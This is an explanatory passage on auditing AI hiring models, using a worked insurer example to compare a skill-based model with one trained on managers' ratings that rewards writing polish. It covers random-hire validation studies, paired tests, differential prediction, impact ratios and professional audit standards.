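The audit should begin with a job analysis, a study of what the work consists of and what abilities it requires. An auditor watches claims handlers at work, interviews them and their supervisors, and lists the tasks with their importance and frequency. For model B, this would show that most of the job is reading policies and judging evidence. That would give the auditor reason to suspect that polish is a proxy objective, but it wouldn't confirm it.

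Managers who like polish may well tell the auditor that the job requires it, and they could be right, since claims handlers write to customers. If polish contributed half as much to performance as skill does, B's correlation with performance would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.50, which would make B as good as A. The auditor should therefore ask for specific tasks in which polish matters and treat the answer as something to test.

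### A measure of performance that the model did not shape

The insurer then needs a measure of performance that neither the model nor its training label has influenced. Managers' ratings are unsuitable for B, which was trained on them. One option is to have an experienced claims handler recheck a random sample of each employee's files, without knowing whose they are or anyone's score, and count the errors. If a language model grades the files instead, the grades may again reflect polish, since many such models favor certain kinds of writing.

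This step would already raise doubts about B. Skill is the only factor that ratings and true performance share, so they correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 among applicants. If file checks and ratings agree this little, the insurer should find out why before it trusts a model trained on the ratings.

File checks also have faults. They miss how customers were treated, for example, and a small sample of files gives a noisy result. If the checks have a reliability of 0.70, B's correlation of 0.30 will show up as about 0.25, and A's 0.50 as about 0.42.

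### Hiring some low scorers at random

If the insurer hires only B's top fifth and runs a predictive study on them, range restriction lowers the correlation with true performance from 0.30 to about 0.15. The usual formula can correct the estimate, but the study needs far more people to distinguish a correlation of 0.15 from zero than one of 0.30.

The better solution is to hire some people at random from all applicants who meet the basic requirements, whatever their scores. The number needed depends on the size of the true correlation, r:

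n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh r)²

The 1.96 is for a test at the 5% level. The 0.84 is for 80% power, meaning a study of this size would detect the correlation four times out of five. Arctanh stretches the scale of correlations so that chance error is about the same size everywhere on it.

| True correlation | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 29 |
| 0.30 | 85 |
| 0.20 | 194 |
| 0.10 | About 780 |

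An employer should usually plan for a correlation of 0.20 rather than 0.30, because imperfect measures of performance lower the correlation and even established tests may predict less than people thought. Dolan (2026), in *Intelligence tests are a weaker predictor of job performance than long believed*, reports on a synthesis of data from over 109,000 workers, in which intelligence tests were less than half as predictive as older benchmarks indicated.

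With 85 random hires, the insurer would probably find, correctly, that B predicts performance, but it couldn't tell how well. If the observed correlation were 0.30, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.09 to 0.48, so B could be nearly useless or nearly as good as A. To show that A is better, the insurer should score the same people with both models and compare the two correlations. This takes about 130 people, or 65 a year for two years.

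Random hires perform at the applicants' average, so the insurer loses 0.42 standard deviations of performance on each one compared with someone B would have picked, or about 55 for 130 people. Switching from B to A gains 0.28 for each new hire, or 56 for a year's 200 hires. If the insurer is using B, the first year's hires after the switch therefore make up for the performance lost in the study, provided that people stay equally long. If it is already using A, it loses 91 and learns only that A works. The insurer can't know beforehand which of these outcomes it will get.

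Some employers can't hire by lottery. An airline, for example, shouldn't pick pilots at random from a pool that includes people who failed a flying test. A milder version randomly selects some applicants to interview, but interviewers may also prefer polished people. If they do, they will reject many of the unpolished applicants the study most needs.

Li and colleagues offer another alternative, an exploring model that favors applicants for whom its predictions are uncertain. They note that always choosing the top scorers is inefficient because it ignores the value of what the employer would learn from other choices. Their method probably improves a model faster than random hiring does. Random hiring is better for an audit because the people hired are a fair sample of the applicants, so the auditor can measure the correlation directly.

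### Changing only the polish

A paired test takes hours instead of years, so the insurer can run it while it waits for performance data. The auditor rewrites real applications in more polished language, without adding or removing evidence of skill, and scores both versions of each.

Model A would give both versions the same score. Model B's score would rise by 0.8 standard deviations for each standard deviation of polish, enough to move an average applicant from the 50th percentile to the 79th. One more standard deviation of polish would lift 28% of all applicants from below the cutoff for the top fifth to above it, while the same increase in skill would lift only 20%. This is strong evidence that B mainly tests polish.

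The hard part is keeping skill fixed while polish varies. A better-organized account of someone's last job may make their real experience easier to see, and it isn't an error for a model to respond to that. People who know the work should therefore check that the two versions contain the same evidence. The audit is also limited to features the auditor thinks to test, such as polish. Tests of a language model's internals may suggest others.

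A paired test can't show that polish is irrelevant to the job. If polish helped people handle claims, B's response to it would be an advantage, so the insurer still needs the performance data.

### Does the same score predict the same performance?

Personnel psychologists check whether a score predicts equally well for different groups, which they call a test of *differential prediction*. The auditor fits one regression to everyone in the study:

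performance = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × (score × group)

Here "group" is 1 for women and 0 for men. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, a given score predicts the same performance for both sexes. If b₂ is 0.2 and b₃ is zero, women perform on average 0.2 standard deviations better than men with the same score, so the tool underrates them. If b₃ isn't zero, predicted performance rises more steeply with score for one sex than for the other.

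Model B would pass, because neither skill nor polish is related to sex. The method also has limits that apply to any tool:

- It needs an unbiased measure of performance. If managers underrate women by as much as the model does, b₂ will be zero.
- It needs a lot of people. Detecting a b₂ of 0.2 with 80% power takes about 700 people, half of them women, and differences in slope are usually harder still to detect.
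- Random error in the scores can create a false difference. Error flattens the line that relates scores to performance, so when one group really is more skilled on average, its members seem to do better than their scores predict, and the other group's seem to do worse.

The same regression becomes much more useful if the auditor replaces the group with the suspected proxy. To measure polish, readers who know nothing about the employees' performance can rate the writing in their old applications. For model B, the result follows from the definitions. Since B = 0.6S + 0.8P, skill equals (B − 0.8P) / 0.6, and putting this into the formula for performance gives:

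expected performance = 0.83 × score − 0.67 × polish

An employee with average polish must have very high skill to score 1.4, and her expected performance is 1.17. An employee whose polish is one standard deviation above average needs less skill to reach the same score, and her expected performance is only 0.50. Polish and performance are unrelated among applicants, but they would have a correlation of about −0.28 among the people B hires.

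This check works even if the insurer hired only top scorers, because the regression compares people with the same score. In an example this tidy, about 40 employees would be enough. Real data would require more, but an employer that can't hire anyone at random should still be able to try the check.

The audit depends on using the right measure of performance. If the auditor used managers' ratings, the coefficient for polish would shrink from −0.67 to −0.17, because those ratings favor polish almost as much as the model's scores do.

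### Impact ratios for each position

The auditor should also calculate impact ratios, separately for each position so that pooling doesn't hide a disparity. Model B's expected ratio is 1.0, but with 500 men and 500 women applying for 200 jobs, chance alone would push the actual ratio below 0.8 about 7% of the time. One low ratio therefore doesn't prove that the model is at fault, but it is a reason to check another year's figures.

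Impact ratios would expose B only if polish differed between groups. Suppose two equally large groups are equally skilled, but one averages half a standard deviation lower on polish, perhaps because fewer of its members grew up speaking English. B would select 25.6% of the more polished group and 14.4% of the other, for an impact ratio of 0.56. A's ratio would still be 1.0. B would fail a bias audit, and the insurer would start asking what the model measures.

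Differential prediction would be a poor substitute for the impact ratio here. The less polished group would perform about 0.13 standard deviations better than its scores predict, and detecting this reliably would take roughly 1,900 people. The two checks measure different things, but the impact ratio is a much quicker way to notice that something is wrong.

### Testing every new version

An audit applies only to the version the auditor tested. Vendors retrain their models, developers replace the underlying language models, and employers edit their prompts. Any of these changes could turn A into B.

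The insurer doesn't need to repeat the two-year study for each new version. It can keep the applications and performance records of its 130 random hires, have each version score those applications, and compute a new validity coefficient in a day. The vendor should never see these records, because a model trained on them would do well on the test without being any better at predicting other people's performance. Paired tests and impact ratios take little enough work to repeat with every update.

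The stored records will also go out of date as the work and the applications change. If most applicants start using language models to write, their applications will vary less in polish, and the remaining differences may depend more on which software they used. Hiring a new group at random every few years would detect these changes.

### Professional standards and a criticism of audits

Personnel psychology has long had written standards for this kind of work. The main ones in the United States are in the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP). The American Psychological Association approved this fifth edition as an official statement. SIOP (2024) says the Principles apply to every selection procedure, including ones that use AI or games, so a vendor can't excuse a missing validation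 study by saying that its technology is new.

The Principles are professional guidance, not law. SIOP has told the EEOC that they are largely consistent with the federal *Uniform Guidelines*, so they could serve much of the same purpose if the government drops the Guidelines.

For audits, SIOP refers readers to *Auditing the AI auditors* (Landers and Behrend, 2023), which lists 12 components of an audit in three categories. The first covers the model itself, including its source data, design, features and outputs. The second covers how employers, applicants and outside observers receive and understand information about the model. The third covers considerations that apply throughout, such as cultural context, respect for the people affected, and the quality of the research behind the developer's claims.

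An auditor who followed this framework should catch model B at two points. They would find from the source data that the training label was managers' ratings, and from the research that the vendor's impressive 0.70 came from the same kind of ratings. The framework also covers much more than the steps above, including whether applicants understand the process and consider it fair.

In *Meaningful Standards for Auditing High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence*, Erdman (2022) reports that Landers and Behrend want internal auditors to use the framework during development and independent auditors to use it afterwards. For B, the internal audit matters more, because the label is easy to change before release and nobody has yet lost a job because of it. Landers told Erdman that many startups don't know the existing ethical and legal standards for hiring by algorithm and sometimes harm people as a result.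 The framework is general by design, so an employer can't use it to decide how large a correlation is large enough. In 2022, Landers and Behrend still hoped to develop more precise standards for particular uses.

More seriously, Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* warns that any kind of audit may certify a bad policy if it begins after an institution has chosen the system's objective. It describes one model as "competently predicting the wrong thing", which is what B does. If the insurer tells its auditor that managers' ratings define good performance, the auditor can follow every other step correctly and still recommend B.

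The framework covers the model's design and source data, so it gives auditors grounds to question the objective. But whoever pays for an audit usually sets its scope, and pymetrics's auditors had agreed not to ask some of the most important questions. An employer that wants a useful answer should let the auditor carry out the job analysis and choose the performance measure. The criticism is right that this is partly a question of power, since managers may not welcome a study that could show that half of what their ratings measure is polish.

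### Cost, delay and small employers

The full audit is slow and expensive. The insurer needs two years of random hires, then perhaps another year before the last of them have a performance record, and experienced staff have to recheck files. Vendors have little reason to volunteer for this. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* says a thorough approach to fairness also takes up highly skilled people's time, and expresses doubt that developers are typically rigorous without oversight or the threat of litigation.

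Many employers also lack the expertise. They tend to trust vendors and copy other employers, according to the CHRO Association's *Evaluating and Selecting AI Vendors*. It also says that AI benefits employers most when they hire in large numbers. Those are the employers that can afford a proper study, so cost is a weak excuse for not doing one.

Having too few hires is a good excuse for a small firm. An employer that hires five people a year would need 17 years to reach 85 hires and almost 39 years to reach 194, and no model lasts that long. The firm can still ask the vendor what the training label was and run paired tests in an afternoon. It also has three realistic alternatives for getting evidence about performance.

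*Pooled studies* combine data from several employers that use the same tool for similar jobs. Seventeen firms with five random hires each would reach 85 in a year. The vendor is best placed to organize this. It should calculate the correlation within each firm and then average, because differences between firms could otherwise distort the result. Pooling doesn't fix a bad measure of performance, though. If managers at all the firms like polish, a pooled study of 1,700 people would put B's correlation with their ratings between about 0.68 and 0.72, but even such a precise result wouldn't show whether B selects good claims handlers.

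*Work samples* need no large study, because they test the work directly. A small insurer could give each finalist a few practice claims and have someone grade the answers without seeing the applications. Work samples have an average validity of 0.33 in Sackett and colleagues' revised estimates, about the same as B's true validity, and the insurer would know what it was testing. But average scores on work samples differ greatly between Black and White applicants, so the insurer should watch its impact ratios.

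A work sample can also check the screening model in weeks instead of years. The insurer could give practice claims to 100 randomly chosen applicants before hiring anyone. If the exercise measured skill perfectly, it would correlate at 1.0 with A's scores and only 0.60 with B's. With a realistic reliability of 0.70, the correlations would be about 0.84 and 0.50. That result would be enough to make the insurer suspicious of B, though it wouldn't prove how applicants would later perform, since people try harder on a test than in daily work.

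*Synthetic validation* divides a job into components and borrows evidence about each one from other jobs that share it. Suppose claims handling is half checking documents and half dealing with upset customers. Earlier studies found that a tool's score correlates with the first at 0.30 and the second at 0.10, and that performance in the two correlates at 0.40. The estimated validity for the whole job is:

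(0.30 + 0.10) / √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.40) = 0.24

A firm with five employees could use this method if its job analysis is right and someone has already studied the tool on each component. New AI tools will often lack such studies. Existing studies may also rely on supervisors' ratings, which would again make the estimate for B too high.
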